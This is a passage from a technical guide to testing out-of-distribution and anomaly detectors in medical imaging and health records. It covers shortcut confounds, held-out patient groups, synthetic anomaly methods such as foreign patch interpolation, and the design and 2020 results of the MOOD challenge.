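When the ID and OOD cases come from different sources, a detector may separate them by a shortcut, a difference unrelated to the intended one, such as a black border, the average brightness or the software that prepared the files. OpenMIBOOD removed several such differences. Most Cholec80 videos have a dark ring around the picture, so it cropped each frame to a rectangle inside the ring. It also realigned images from a brain scanner that stored them in an unusual orientation, and discarded four groups of stroke scans with visibly poorer quality.

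Some differences in processing remained. The publishers of the brain tumour dataset had resampled the scans and removed the skull before release, while Gutbrod and colleagues did this themselves for the healthy and stroke scans. MDSEns had an AUROC above 0.999 on the tumour scans, but it may have detected the tumours, traces of the different processing, or both.

The intensive care test has similar weaknesses. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prepared eICU with one published program and MIMIC-IV with another. Their summaries of each patient's measurements included how many times staff had recorded each one. If nurses in one hospital record blood pressure every 15 minutes and those in another every hour, a detector could tell the collections apart from the counts alone, even for two patients with the same illness. An AUROC of 1.00 between the collections is therefore weak evidence that a detector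 would find an unusual patient.

Several checks can expose a shortcut. The easiest is to train a small classifier to tell the two sources apart using only simple properties of each file, such as average brightness, the share of black pixels, image resolution or the number of missing values. If this classifier does as well as the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that it recognises disease. Gutbrod and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3D segmentation by Vasiliuk and colleagues, in which a simple comparison of brightness distributions performed as well as detectors based on deep networks.

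A stronger check also runs the detector on ordinary cases from the OOD source. Suppose a detector trained at hospital A flags 5% of healthy scans from A and 90% of tumour scans from hospital B. If it also flags 85% of healthy scans from B, nearly all of its apparent success came from the change of hospital. OpenMIBOOD could support a test like this. Gutbrod and colleagues removed Cholec80 frames with instruments that appear in the training data from the benchmark, but an evaluator could restore them as a separate control group.

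Datasets from segmentation challenges include an outline of each lesion, which allows another check. The evaluator fills the outlined area with texture from nearby healthy tissue and runs the detector again. If the score stays high, something other than the lesion is raising it. Pasting the same patch into healthy scans shows whether the editing itself raises the score.

For health records, Zadorozhny and colleagues propose splitting the data on one known variable and calculating how much each variable contributed to the detector's scores. They use Shapley values, which divide a score among the variables according to how much each one changes it, on average, when added to the others. If the variable that defines the split contributes little and the number of measurements contributes a lot, the detector is probably relying on a shortcut. Correlated variables can make the result harder to interpret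 because their contributions are divided among them.

### Holding out a group from the same dataset

The most reliable way to avoid differences between sources is to take both the in-distribution and OOD cases from one source. The evaluator chooses a recorded attribute, such as a particular diagnosis, treatment, hospital or scanner, and removes every case with that attribute from the training data to serve as OOD cases. One program can prepare all the files, and the labels come with the records. For example, eICU covers many hospitals, so an evaluator could leave one out of the training data and still process every patient in the same way.

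Zadorozhny and colleagues sort such groups into three families: patients outside fixed criteria, such as an age limit; patients whose status can change, for example because they start a treatment; and patients with a new or rare disease. Besides the length-of-stay and COVID-19 tests described earlier, they tried groups defined by treatment. Patients on a ventilator supplied 15,374 OOD cases and patients on continuous blood filtration supplied 1,610. Because a variable that directly recorded either treatment would have made the test trivial, the data included none, and a detector had to infer the treatment from the other measurements.

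Groups drawn from the same records can easily be too small. Only 57 cases involved enoximone, a heart drug, and only ten patients in the test of discharge destinations had died in the unit.

The COVID-19 test was a partial exception to the single-source design. Its 130 confirmed and 140 suspected cases were from the same intensive care unit, but came through a separate national collection. The best detector did well on both groups. It might have responded to severe lung disease, which suspected cases may also have had, or to differences in how the two collections recorded patients. Testing it on patients without COVID-19 from the national collection, if it held any, would help show which.

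Scores usually fall sharply when the training and OOD data come from the same source. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also split each collection by age, training on patients over 70 and treating younger adults as OOD. The best AUROC was 0.52 in eICU and 0.57 in MIMIC-IV, close to guessing. A split by ethnic group in eICU gave at most 0.61. The highest score from any of these splits, 0.80, came from training on MIMIC-IV patients first admitted to the cardiovascular unit and treating patients from other units as OOD.

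Overlap between the groups explains some, but not all, of the detectors' poor results. Patients aged 69 and 71 can have identical measurements, and a model that predicts deaths may work equally well for both. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may overlap heavily. They also tested the detectors on records with one value multiplied by ten, where the difference was certain, and many still did poorly.

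A held-out group can be a poor test for two further reasons. The attribute that defines it may be correlated with others, since patients scanned on an old machine were also treated in earlier years. The attribute may also have no effect on the model that the detector is supposed to protect. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for examining both problems in *CURE-OOD*. They took CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer, collected between 2005 and 2017, and trained models to predict how long each patient would live and how long they would remain free of each of three kinds of recurrence. They then split the scans by four settings stored in the image files: the distance between pixels, exposure time, slice thickness and the current in the X-ray tube. Combining the four settings with the four outcomes gave 16 tests.

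The models generally did worse on scans with unfamiliar settings, but the drop in performance varied greatly and had little relation to how detectable the shift was. For the detector that Zhao and colleagues propose, the rank correlation between performance drop and detectability was only 0.05. A detector could therefore rank highly on such a benchmark by flagging harmless changes while missing the ones that make predictions worse.

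### OOD cases identical to normal ones

Repurposed data can also contain OOD cases that are indistinguishable from normal ones. In *When Identical Rows Disagree*, Deng (2026) searched for exact duplicates in OddBench, a public collection of 690 tabular datasets for anomaly detection. In 137 datasets, about one in five, at least one test "anomaly" was identical to a training row presented as normal. In 355 datasets, the training and test data shared at least one row, and in 147, the same row appeared with both labels.

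A detector that always gives the same input the same score cannot separate identical rows with different labels. Deng uses this to calculate the highest AUROC such a detector could reach on each test set. This limit was below 0.95 in 17 datasets and below 0.90 in seven of those, so conflicting labels within the test set itself lower the limit only slightly for most datasets.

Repeated rows also affect comparisons between detectors. When Deng counted each distinct row once per label instead of every time it appeared, the AUROC changed by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 datasets, depending on the detector. On 30 datasets, a different detector ranked first among the four.

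Deng does not treat these duplicates as proof of mistakes. Two card payments may look identical because the publisher removed the account number and time, even though only one was fraudulent. De-identification can create the problem by deleting the only information that separated a normal case from an abnormal one. An evaluator can search for exact duplicates in minutes and should do so before training. The search misses near-duplicates, such as two records that differ only by rounding.

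### A held-out-group test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts survival from CT scans with 2 mm slices, and wants to know whether a detector would flag scans with 2.5 mm slices. Thicker slices have less noise but blur fine detail. The data and results below come from Zhao and colleagues, but the additional checks are suggestions for what an evaluator could add.

The scans are grouped by slice thickness, which the image files already record, so nobody has to label anything. Of the 2,366 scans, 1,614 have 2 mm slices and 752 have 2.5 mm slices. The larger group becomes the in-distribution (ID) data, to leave enough scans for training. Each patient contributes one scan, so no patient can appear in both groups.

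Zhao and colleagues drew 100 scans at random from each group for testing and trained the survival model on 1,200 of the other 2 mm scans and no 2.5 mm scans. An evaluator who needs OOD examples for tuning should take them from a different shift, such as exposure time, and keep slice thickness for the final test.

**Compare the groups.** Before running a detector, the evaluator compares the two sets of patients by year of treatment, age, tumour stage and the other scanner settings. If most of the 2.5 mm scans are from earlier years, the evaluator can select 2 mm scans from the same years for the test. This step matters especially for the detector that Zhao and colleagues propose, HazardDev. Its score is

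Σᵢ (h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ)),

where h(tᵢ) is the patient's predicted risk of dying in period i after surviving until then, and h̄(tᵢ) is the average predicted risk in the training data. Positive and negative differences cancel, so a high score simply means a higher predicted risk than average. If the patients with 2.5 mm scans were sicker, HazardDev would separate the groups even if slice thickness had no effect on the model.

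**Measuring the harm.** Zhao and colleagues measured the survival model's accuracy with the concordance index. Among pairs of patients where it is known who died first, this is the share in which the model gave that patient the higher risk. The index was 0.658 on 2 mm scans and 0.657 on 2.5 mm scans, so the change made almost no difference to how accurately the model predicted overall survival.

HazardDev had an AUROC of 0.54 and MSP had 0.50. With 100 scans in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.54 runs from about 0.46 to 0.62, which includes 0.50, the AUROC expected from guessing. The evaluator could narrow the interval without collecting new data by testing on all 752 of the 2.5 mm scans and the 414 scans with 2 mm slices left out of training, provided that none of them had been used for tuning. For the same AUROC, the interval would then run from about 0.51 to 0.58.

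As a control, the evaluator randomly splits the 2 mm test scans into two halves, labels one half OOD, and repeats this many times. The average AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it isn't, the code has an error.

Whether a low score counts against a detector may depend on the outcome the model predicts. For overall survival, a detector that ignores slice thickness does no harm, and one that flagged every 2.5 mm scan would withhold about a third of the patients from a model that works for them. When the model predicted whether cancer would return in nearby lymph nodes, its concordance index fell from 0.741 to 0.577 on the thicker slices, and HazardDev's AUROC was only 0.52. The detector may have missed a dangerous shift, but only 134 of the 2,366 patients had this kind of recurrence, so each test group of 100 would contain about six. The evaluator would need a larger test group before deciding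 whether the hospital should keep 2.5 mm scans away from that model.

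## Making synthetic anomalies

An evaluator who can neither collect the necessary anomalies nor find them in public data can still make them, usually by altering normal scans. Developers also train detectors on synthetic anomalies, hoping that a network that learns to find artificial alterations will also find real disease. Researchers devised most of the methods below for training, but the same methods can produce a test set.

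### Ways to make an abnormal scan

The simplest alterations affect the whole scan. Blurring imitates patient movement, added noise imitates a weak signal, and deleting slices imitates an interrupted scan. In *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020) also rotated brain scans and tested their brain detector on a scan of an abdomen. Such cases are suitable for testing a detector that screens inputs for another model, but they reveal little about whether a detector would find a small lesion.

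Another method is to insert a foreign object. Pinaya, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised brain imaging 3D anomaly detection and segmentation with transformers*, pasted simple shapes into 100 small head CT images and set every pixel of each shape to the minimum or maximum brightness. The shapes don't look like disease, but the researchers used them because they wanted anomalies with known outlines and adjustable properties while developing their detector. They later tested it on real lesions.

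Simulated lesions imitate disease more closely. A crude version adds the same amount of brightness to every pixel inside a sphere. In *Many tasks make light work*, Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2023) made the change fade out towards the edge. They also deformed tissue by moving pixels towards or away from a chosen centre. In one setting, the point halfway from the centre to the edge takes the brightness of the point three quarters of the way out, so the surroundings seem drawn inwards. Moving pixels outwards instead looks like a growth pushing tissue aside. A convincing tumour would need both the brightness change and the deformation, as well as a realistic texture.

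Generative models, such as diffusion models, learn to produce new images from examples. Some must be trained on at least a few real anomalies, which the evaluator lacks, and their output may not differ much from those examples. A model trained on confidential scans might also reproduce parts of them.

### Foreign patch interpolation

A further approach takes its abnormal content from a second healthy person. Tan and colleagues' version, foreign patch interpolation (FPI), won the first MOOD competition and became the starting point for many later methods. It works as follows:

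1. Take two normal scans, i and j, and select the slice with the same number from each.
2. Choose a square patch at random, with a width between 10% and 40% of the image's width.
3. Draw a mixing factor α at random between 0 and 1.
4. Replace each pixel of scan i inside the patch with x′ = (1 − α)xᵢ + αxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the brightness of that pixel in the two scans. Leave all other pixels alone.
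5. Label the pixels inside the patch α, except where the two scans were identical, and label all others 0.

Tan and colleagues do not align the scans first, because differences in anatomy and position make the patch foreign. They train a network to predict α for every pixel and use its prediction as the anomaly score.

The table shows an invented row of seven pixels. The patch covers pixels 2 to 6, and α is 0.5.

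| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan i | 40 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Scan j | 70 | 70 | 72 | 84 | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| FPI | 40 | 55 | 57 | 64 | 57 | 55 | 40 |
| FPI with smoothed edges | 40 | 43 | 51 | 64 | 51 | 43 | 40 |
| Poisson blending | 40 | 40 | 42 | 54 | 42 | 40 | 40 |

For pixel 4, FPI gives 0.5 × 44 + 0.5 × 84 = 64. Scan j is brighter overall, so the altered row jumps from 40 to 55 at the edge of the patch, where scan i stays at 40. A network can find the patch from that jump without learning anything about healthy anatomy.

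### Hiding the seam

Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023), in *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, changed both the outline of the patch and its edge. To make new outlines, they simulated a round brush that starts in the middle of an empty 3D block. At each step, the brush moves and its radius grows or shrinks, both by random amounts, and everything it touches becomes part of the shape. They made 300 such shapes, stretched and rotated them for more variety, and used them alongside boxes and spheres.

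To soften the edge, they blurred the shape before mixing the scans, so the mixing factor rises gradually from 0 at the border to α in the middle. In the table, the factors for pixels 1 to 7 are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Pixel 2 becomes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 43. The step at the edge shrinks from 15 to 3, and the largest steps are now near the centre.

They also measured how much a detector depended on the seam by training one on sharp-edged boxes and testing it on abdominal CT scans with other kinds of alteration. Its pixel-level AP was 0.845, but fell to 0.740 when they added 60 scans whose alterations had soft edges. Extra abnormal scans raise the prevalence, which tends to raise AP, so the drop probably understates how hard the soft-edged cases were.

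Smoothing did not help at first. A detector trained on a mixture of sharp and smoothed boxes scored only 0.681 on the full test, because it did better on the harder anomalies but worse on the sharp-edged ones. Adding the complex shapes raised the sharp-edge detector to 0.817 and the mixed one to 0.721, and combining the two gave 0.881. After the researchers doubled the patch width and changed how the detector scans each image, the mixed detector scored 0.894, the sharp-edge detector 0.874, and a combination 0.940. They won MOOD in 2022 with a combination of this kind. The complex shapes helped in both comparisons, but the evidence for smoothing is less clear, since its benefit came mostly from combining detectors with different weaknesses.

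Tan, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation*, removed the seam in another way. Poisson blending copies the differences between neighbouring pixels from scan j instead of their brightness, and keeps the brightness of scan i at the border. It finds the values f inside the patch that minimise

∫ |∇f − ∇xⱼ|², with f = xᵢ on the border,

where ∇ is the change in brightness from one point to the next. In the table, scan j rises by 2 and then by 12 towards the centre, so the blended row goes from 40 to 42 to 54. Its overall brightness has disappeared, and only the extra height of the central peak remains. Tan and colleagues' own version also uses α to decide which scan's differences take precedence at each point.

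### What an evaluator gains

Synthetic anomalies come with exact labels. As Jeremy Tan told *MICCAI 2021 Daily* (2021), whoever introduces an irregularity knows where it is and how much it changed the image. No radiologist has to search for it, although the supposedly normal scan underneath may still contain an undetected disease.

A label should describe what actually changed. In the Poisson row, only pixel 4 differs from scan i, yet labelling the whole patch α would mark all five pixels as equally abnormal. Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, therefore calculate the label from the change in brightness. Baugh and colleagues found that one of their formulas gave even invisible changes a label of about 0.1. They replaced it with

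y = 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the change in brightness and σ sets how large a change must be to matter. With σ = 10, a change of 1 gets a label of 0.005, the change of 10 at pixel 4 gets 0.39, and a change of 30 gets 0.99.

The second advantage of synthetic anomalies is quantity. A program can put 100 alterations into 100 normal scans in minutes, without the screening needed to find rare real cases. It can also put 10,000 alterations into the same scans, which gives a more precise measure of how a detector responds to different alterations. But the scans would still come from only 100 people, so the extra cases don't show how the detector would perform on other patients.

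Synthesis also lets an evaluator vary one property at a time. Large real lesions may also be brighter than small ones or occur in different places, so it is hard to tell which property made a detector succeed. With synthetic lesions, the evaluator can keep position and contrast fixed while testing diameters of 4, 8 and 16 mm, then fix the diameter and vary the contrast. The results show how small or faint a lesion the detector can reliably find. Each altered scan also has its unaltered original as a control, with the same patient, scanner and software. This removes the differences between sources that make repurposed datasets hard to interpret, although a detector may respond to traces of the editing instead.

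### Faults and how to check for them

To check directly whether a detector responds to visible seams, the evaluator can make each anomaly twice, once with a sharp edge and once with a soft one, and compare the detector's scores. Rotating or resizing a patch also blurs it slightly, and a detector can pick up that blur even when the patch's edge is invisible. To test for this, the evaluator cuts a patch from a healthy scan, rotates it, rotates it back and returns it to its original place. The anatomy has not changed, so if the score rises, the detector is responding to the editing.

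**Impossible anatomy.** Pasting a random patch from one image into another can put lung tissue inside the liver or leave a piece of skull floating outside the head. Schlüter and colleagues reduce such cases by resampling the patch until it contains part of the object in the source image and lands mostly on the object in the target image. They acknowledge that their anomalies still look artificial to a person. An evaluator can ask a radiologist to review a random sample and mark the anatomically impossible cases, then calculate the detector's score with and without them. Impossible cases are still useful for testing a detector that screens inputs for another model, because a corrupted file can also look impossible.

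Some synthetic alterations are too slight to matter. If α is close to 0, or the two scans happen to look alike inside the patch, FPI changes almost nothing. Schlüter and colleagues argue that some Poisson-blended anomalies are so subtle that they may be ordinary variation. Labelling these as OOD penalises a detector that correctly treats them as normal. If two scans of the same healthy person are available, an alteration smaller than the difference between them should not count as an anomaly. When the detector protects another model, the evaluator can also check whether the alteration changes that model's output.

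Synthetic anomalies can vary in size and still cover only a few types. *Synthesis4AD* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares five earlier methods for making defects in 3D scans of industrial parts. All five could make rounded bumps or dents and two could make scratches, but none could make bends, cracks or irregular damage. Sun and colleagues call the defects made by these methods "toy-level" and add the missing types. To make a crack, for example, they delete the points close to a plane through the object and randomly vary the cutting distance so that the edges are jagged. For a medical test, the evaluator can list the abnormalities the detector should find, such as bright and dark lesions, diffuse changes and missing tissue, and note which ones no synthetic type resembles. Leaving out one synthetic type at a time then shows whether a single type decides which detector ranks first.

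### Do better-looking anomalies work better?

Developers often judge synthetic anomalies by eye. According to *nnOOD* (2022), a framework for comparing methods of making synthetic anomalies, Schlüter and colleagues' method has many settings that its developers originally chose for each dataset by looking at the results. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that such settings can determine whether a detector works at all, and that developers usually have no labelled anomalies to guide the choice. A numerical measure of image quality that predicted how useful the synthetic anomalies were would therefore save a lot of work.

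In *ASBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for one. They used 12 synthesis methods to train four detectors on five datasets of photographs of industrial products, then tested the detectors on real defects. They also scored the synthetic images with six common quality measures. Some compare synthetic images with real ones pixel by pixel or by their structure, and others compare the two collections as a whole. For each dataset, the researchers calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the detectors' AUROC across the 12 methods.

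Most of the 30 correlations were weak. The clearest exception was the Inception Score, which rates how varied and recognisable a set of images is. It had a correlation of 0.60 with AUROC on one dataset and 0.69 on another, but close to zero on two of the others. With only 12 methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and one or two of 30 would do so by chance. (The published p-values for the dataset with the 0.69 repeat those of another dataset, apparently by mistake.)

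Zhang and colleagues conclude that image quality and detection performance are unrelated, but twelve methods are too few to establish that. The Kernel Inception Distance, which measures the distance between synthetic and real images, had a negative correlation with AUROC on all five datasets, ranging from −0.03 to −0.42, as one would expect if realism helped a little. The results do show that none of the six measures is reliable enough to replace training and testing a detector. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the measures rate the whole image, while the anomaly usually fills a small part.

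Variety seemed to matter more than realism. Methods that drew irregular regions from random noise did better than simple cut-and-paste, and generative models trained on real defects had no clear advantage over these noise-based methods. Restricting anomalies to the foreground object, which should make them more plausible, brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered performance. No method was best on every dataset, but most of the 11 mixtures of methods tested did better than the best single method in the mixture.

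All of this concerns synthetic anomalies used for training on industrial images. An anomaly can be useful in training because it is strange enough to help a network learn, but that does not justify using it in a test. *ASBench* did not examine whether more realistic test cases measure a detector's performance more accurately, in medicine or elsewhere.

### Separate generators for training and testing

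A detector should not be trained and tested on anomalies from the same generator, because it can learn to recognise that generator's alterations very well and fail on all others. Tan and colleagues saw this when they trained versions of their detector with α restricted to 0 or 1, so that each patch was either unchanged or fully replaced. These versions could not reliably detect other kinds of alteration. Testing them only on more replaced patches would probably have hidden the problem.

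For their own test, Tan and colleagues altered spheres instead of squares. They added a constant or random noise to the brightness inside each sphere, deformed it, or replaced its contents with tissue from a nearby position or from the opposite side of the body. On brain scans, FPI had an AUROC of 0.93, while three detectors that had never seen synthetic anomalies scored about 0.50. (Those three had an AP of about 0.76, which looks better only because three quarters of the test scans were abnormal.)

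Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained on patches finds similar synthetic anomalies relatively easily. A square of foreign tissue and a sphere of displaced tissue are made by different programs, but both are small regions of misplaced anatomy, often with an abrupt edge. Testing on such cases favours detectors trained on patches over autoencoders, regardless of which would find more disease. The test alterations therefore need to differ from the training alterations in kind, not just in shape or random seed.

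The rule also applies to tuning. Tan and colleagues warn that choosing a model by its performance on some anomalies biases it towards anomalies of that kind, so they fixed the length of training in advance. Baugh and colleagues instead divided five alterations between training and validation: patches from the same dataset, patches from another dataset, pulling tissue inwards, pushing it outwards, and a smooth change in brightness. They caution that the validation score will be too optimistic if the two groups are too similar. Their list carries some of that risk, since the first two alterations differ only in where the patches come from and the next two are opposites.

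Even careful researchers can let training and testing overlap. Naval Marimont and Tarroni used different types of anomaly for each, but the same smoothing routine for both. They also doubled the patch size after noticing that their method did poorly on larger synthetic anomalies. Their final AP of 0.940 was therefore partly a result of tuning, and their win on unseen scans is stronger evidence for the method.

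An evaluator who compares several detectors should ask each developer which alterations the detector was trained and tuned on, and choose others for the test. The healthy scans, including those that supply patches, should also be new to the detectors. The evaluator should fix the generator's settings before running any detector and report a separate score for each type of alteration. If a developer will not say what the training involved, and the detector finds one type of alteration far more easily than the rest, it may have been trained or tuned on that type.

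## Running a shared challenge with a hidden test set

A shared challenge separates the people who make the test anomalies from the people who develop the detectors.

The best-documented example for OOD detection is the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD). A group at the German Cancer Research Center first ran it in 2020 alongside MICCAI, an annual conference on medical image computing. The organisers write in their original plan, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge* (Zimmerer, Petersen and colleagues, 2020), that they knew of no earlier challenge on OOD or anomaly detection.

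MOOD has two tasks. In the sample-level task, the software gives each scan a single score between 0 and 1. In the pixel-level task, it gives every pixel a score, which could show a physician where to look.

### Choosing the scans

| | Brain | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|
| People | Healthy adults aged 22 to 35 | Adults aged 50 or over, due for a screening colonoscopy |
| Scans | MRI from one scanner and protocol | CT from at least 15 sites |
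| Training scans | 800 | 550 |
| Sample-level test cases | 688 | 599 |
| Pixel-level test cases | 542 | 358 |

The organisers took the normal and abnormal test cases from the same two public collections. According to the 2020 plan, this avoids differences between sources that would make the results hard to interpret. Every scan in a collection also went through the same cropping, resampling and brightness shift.

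Drawing every case from these collections leaves few real diseases to test on, since healthy volunteers in their twenties and early thirties rarely have any. It also makes the range of "normal" brain scans unusually narrow. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* describes the scanner as a customised research machine with stronger gradient coils than the commercial model. Scans from an ordinary hospital would vary more, and a detector trained on the MOOD scans might flag many of them.

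The abdominal collection partly makes up for this. Zimmerer and colleagues chose the brain because most research on medical anomaly detection uses brain scans, and the abdomen because it is less uniform, not symmetrical and closer to clinical practice. Each team had to use the same method on both collections, but could train it separately on each and adjust its settings. A method that works only on the organ it was designed for would therefore do badly on half of the test.

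### Seven kinds of anomaly

Zimmerer and colleagues sorted the anomalies into seven categories and acknowledge the sorting is subjective. Four categories affect the whole scan, and the table lists these from most to least severe. The other three affect one part of the scan.

| Category | Extent | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Destructions | Whole scan | Changes that make the scan invalid, such as missing slices |
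| Alterations | Whole scan | Obvious changes that leave the scan valid, such as heavy blurring |
| Medical conditions | Whole scan | Rare conditions and variations, often not confined to one area |
| Global corruptions | Whole scan | Slight changes, such as deformations, that are noticeable only after seeing very many scans |
| Images | One part | An ordinary picture, such as a gorilla, rendered into the scan |
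| Pathologies | One part | Tumours or lesions added to a healthy scan |
| Local corruptions | One part | Changed contrast or shuffled pixels |

Most of the anomalies are synthetic, which gave the organisers exact outlines and control over size, contrast and texture. The pixel-level task depends on these outlines, so in 2020 it contained only local, synthetic anomalies.

The test set also contains a few natural anomalies. Before choosing the training scans, the organisers set aside scans showing certain real conditions and added them to the sample-level test.

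Zimmerer and colleagues argue that a detector has to work on anomalies nobody has predicted, so a wide range of artificial anomalies may be a better test of its general performance than a few common diseases. This argument depends on the artificial anomalies resembling the ones hospitals see. A hospital interested in brain tumours might still prefer a test that uses real brain tumours.

### What the organisers keep secret

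The organisers have never released the test cases. They also withhold the exact anomaly types and the preprocessing details, and in 2020 they withheld the proportion of abnormal cases.

Hiding the anomaly types prevents teams from training for them. Preprocessing needs protection because the underlying scans are public. A dishonest team could download the original collection, store a compact copy of each scan in its software and compare every test case with its original. Any difference would reveal a synthetic anomaly, even if the software had learned nothing about anatomy. Zimmerer and colleagues designed the preprocessing to make this comparison harder by making the challenge scans clearly different from the originals.

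A team could still work out the cropping and brightness shift by finding the people from its processed training scans in the public collection and comparing the two versions. The challenge rules offer further protection. They forbid additional training data, and only teams that publish their code can win, so a program containing hundreds of stored scans would be easy to notice.

The organisers give a different reason for hiding the proportion of abnormal cases, which is to stop teams from adjusting their scores to it. Knowing the proportion helps less with average precision (AP), which depends only on the order of the scores. It helps more when software has to decide which cases to flag, since a team that knew half the cases were abnormal could flag the highest-scoring half. In the 2024 plan, the organisers do say they keep the proportion between one half and two thirds, so between 229 and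 344 of the 688 brain cases in the sample-level test are normal.

Keeping the anomalies secret also has limits. The 2022 runners-up thought competitors could guess most of MOOD's alterations, and each new edition gives returning teams another chance to learn which methods score well.

### From container to score

Teams submit their software in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The organisers can then run it on their own computers without releasing the test cases. Some challenges instead publish the test cases without labels and collect the teams' answers. This is simpler to run, but a team could inspect the cases and correct its answers by hand.

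The process has five steps:

1. **Build the container.** The German Cancer Research Center publishes an example container, some simple detectors to start from and the code that calculates the scores.
2. **Test it on the toy cases.** For each collection, the organisers released four of these: one normal scan and three with a sphere of random brightness placed inside. The team runs its container on them and calculates its own scores.
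3. **Submit it to the toy queue.** The organisers run the container on the same four cases and return the scores. If they differ from the team's own, something has gone wrong in the packaging. These trial runs do not count as entries.
4. **Enter the challenge.** The organisers run the container on the hidden test set, with up to ten minutes for each case in 2020. The team again receives only its toy-case scores and the computing time.
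5. **Wait for the ranking.** If a team has entered more than once, only its latest entry counts.

Toy cases let a team check whether its container is broken without learning anything about the hidden anomalies. They can also guide development somewhat, since the 2020 rankings on similar spheres partly agreed with the final rankings.

When software fails to process a case, the organisers assign that case an abnormality score of 0, the lowest possible. This gives teams no reason to skip difficult cases in the sample-level task, because skipping an abnormal scan has the same effect as calling it normal. But a program that crashes on a normal scan also receives the ideal score for it, and one that crashes on a scan with missing slices receives the worst, although in a hospital the crash might alert somebody to the damaged file.

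The sources give different limits on entries. Zimmerer and colleagues report a maximum of ten in 2020, but the plans for 2020, 2022 and 2024 all allow three. On the challenge's forum, an organiser told Maëlys Solal, a participant in 2024, that the limit was three, that teams could have more if a run failed, and that the main purpose was to avoid congestion. That concern is reasonable, because an entry that used its full ten minutes on each of the 1,287 sample-level cases would occupy a computer for about nine days.

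In many challenges, a cap on entries also stops teams from tuning their software to the test set. MOOD relies less on the cap for this because teams do not receive their hidden-test scores after each entry. But this also means that a team whose method works on spheres but fails on real anatomy will not find out until the ranking appears.

Later challenges on other medical imaging tasks make similar choices. ODELIA 2025, on breast MRI, runs its containers without internet access, so a program can't send the test cases to its developers, and allows five minutes per case. According to HECKTOR 2026's *submission instructions*, teams first run a sanity check on three images, then enter up to three containers in a validation phase with about 50 images and a public leaderboard. Only the top 15 teams reach the final test. This design gives teams feedback and saves computing time, but it also lets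 them adjust their software to the validation images. For OOD detection, the validation phase would need different kinds of anomaly from the final test, or teams would learn which kinds to expect.

### The 2020 results

Of 65 registered participants, 11 were active, and each task received eight valid entries. Zimmerer and colleagues ranked the teams by AP on each of the two collections, then chose the overall ranking that differed least from those two rankings. The table lists every team's AP, with two teams that chose to remain anonymous shown as A1 and A2.

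| Team | Sample-level rank | Brain | Abdomen | Pixel-level rank | Brain | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | 1 | 0.962 | 0.874 | 1 | 0.449 | 0.394 |
| Naval Marimont | 2 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 3 | 0.273 | 0.217 |
| Canon Medical | 3 | 0.845 | 0.871 | 2 | 0.416 | 0.288 |
| NUDT | 4 | 0.792 | 0.876 | 5 | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Tuluptceva | 5 | 0.840 | 0.861 | 3 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| A1 | 6 | 0.831 | 0.780 | 7 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
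| Saase | 7 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 6 | 0.204 | 0.014 |
| A2 | 7 | 0.634 | 0.816 | 8 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

FPI, the team that devised foreign patch interpolation, had a clear lead on the brain. On the abdomen, five teams scored within 0.015 of one another, so their order means little. NUDT, which came fourth, had the highest abdominal score.

Sample-level and pixel-level AP are not comparable, because random scores give an AP roughly equal to the share of abnormal cases or pixels. If half to two thirds of the cases were abnormal in 2020 as well, guessing would have scored between 0.50 and 0.67 in the sample-level task. A2's 0.634 on the brain would beat guessing if half the cases were abnormal, but not if two thirds were. An anomaly usually fills only a small part of a scan, so guessing at the pixel level would score close to zero, and 0.449 is a much better result than it looks. Computing pixel-level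 AP over all the scans at once would have taken too long, so the organisers calculated it for batches of 20 scans and averaged the results.

Most teams scored lower at the pixel level on the abdomen than on the brain. Zimmerer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most teams developed their methods on the brain and adapted them afterwards. The abdominal scans are four times as large, contain several organs and come from older people with many harmless variations. All the teams also lost some information about position by analysing the scans slice by slice instead of in three dimensions, perhaps because of the time limit. Saase's method aligned each scan with a standard brain template and measured what a simple linear model of healthy brains could not explain. Its pixel-level score fell from 0.204 on the brain to 0.014 on the abdomen.

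To compare the categories fairly, the organisers assembled a separate test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans and a fixed number from each subcategory. The methods detected anomalies that affected the whole scan more easily than local ones, and they generally did worse as anomalies became harder for people to see. In a further test that used a single artificial sphere, most methods did better when the sphere was larger or contrasted more with its surroundings. They also detected very bright spheres more easily than very dark ones, probably because the background of the scans is black.

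The organisers also reported FPR@95, the false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. With 100 normal and 100 abnormal scans, a physician who read only the flagged scans would read 95 at an FPR@95 of 0. At 50%, the physician would read 145 of the 200, which saves about a quarter of the work. At 100%, the physician would read 195, which saves almost none.

For some anomalies that destroyed or corrupted the whole scan, the best detectors reached 0. For most others, especially local and medical anomalies, Zimmerer and colleagues report that the detectors could not even halve the number of cases to inspect. They presumably mean the normal cases, since even a perfect detector could barely halve the total in a test where half the cases are abnormal.

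These results suggest that the methods of 2020 could have screened out badly damaged files. The organisers question how useful this would be, because a trained physician would quickly notice such damage. The results varied so much between types of anomaly that the organisers found it hard to recommend any of the methods for general use.

### Changes from 2021 to 2024

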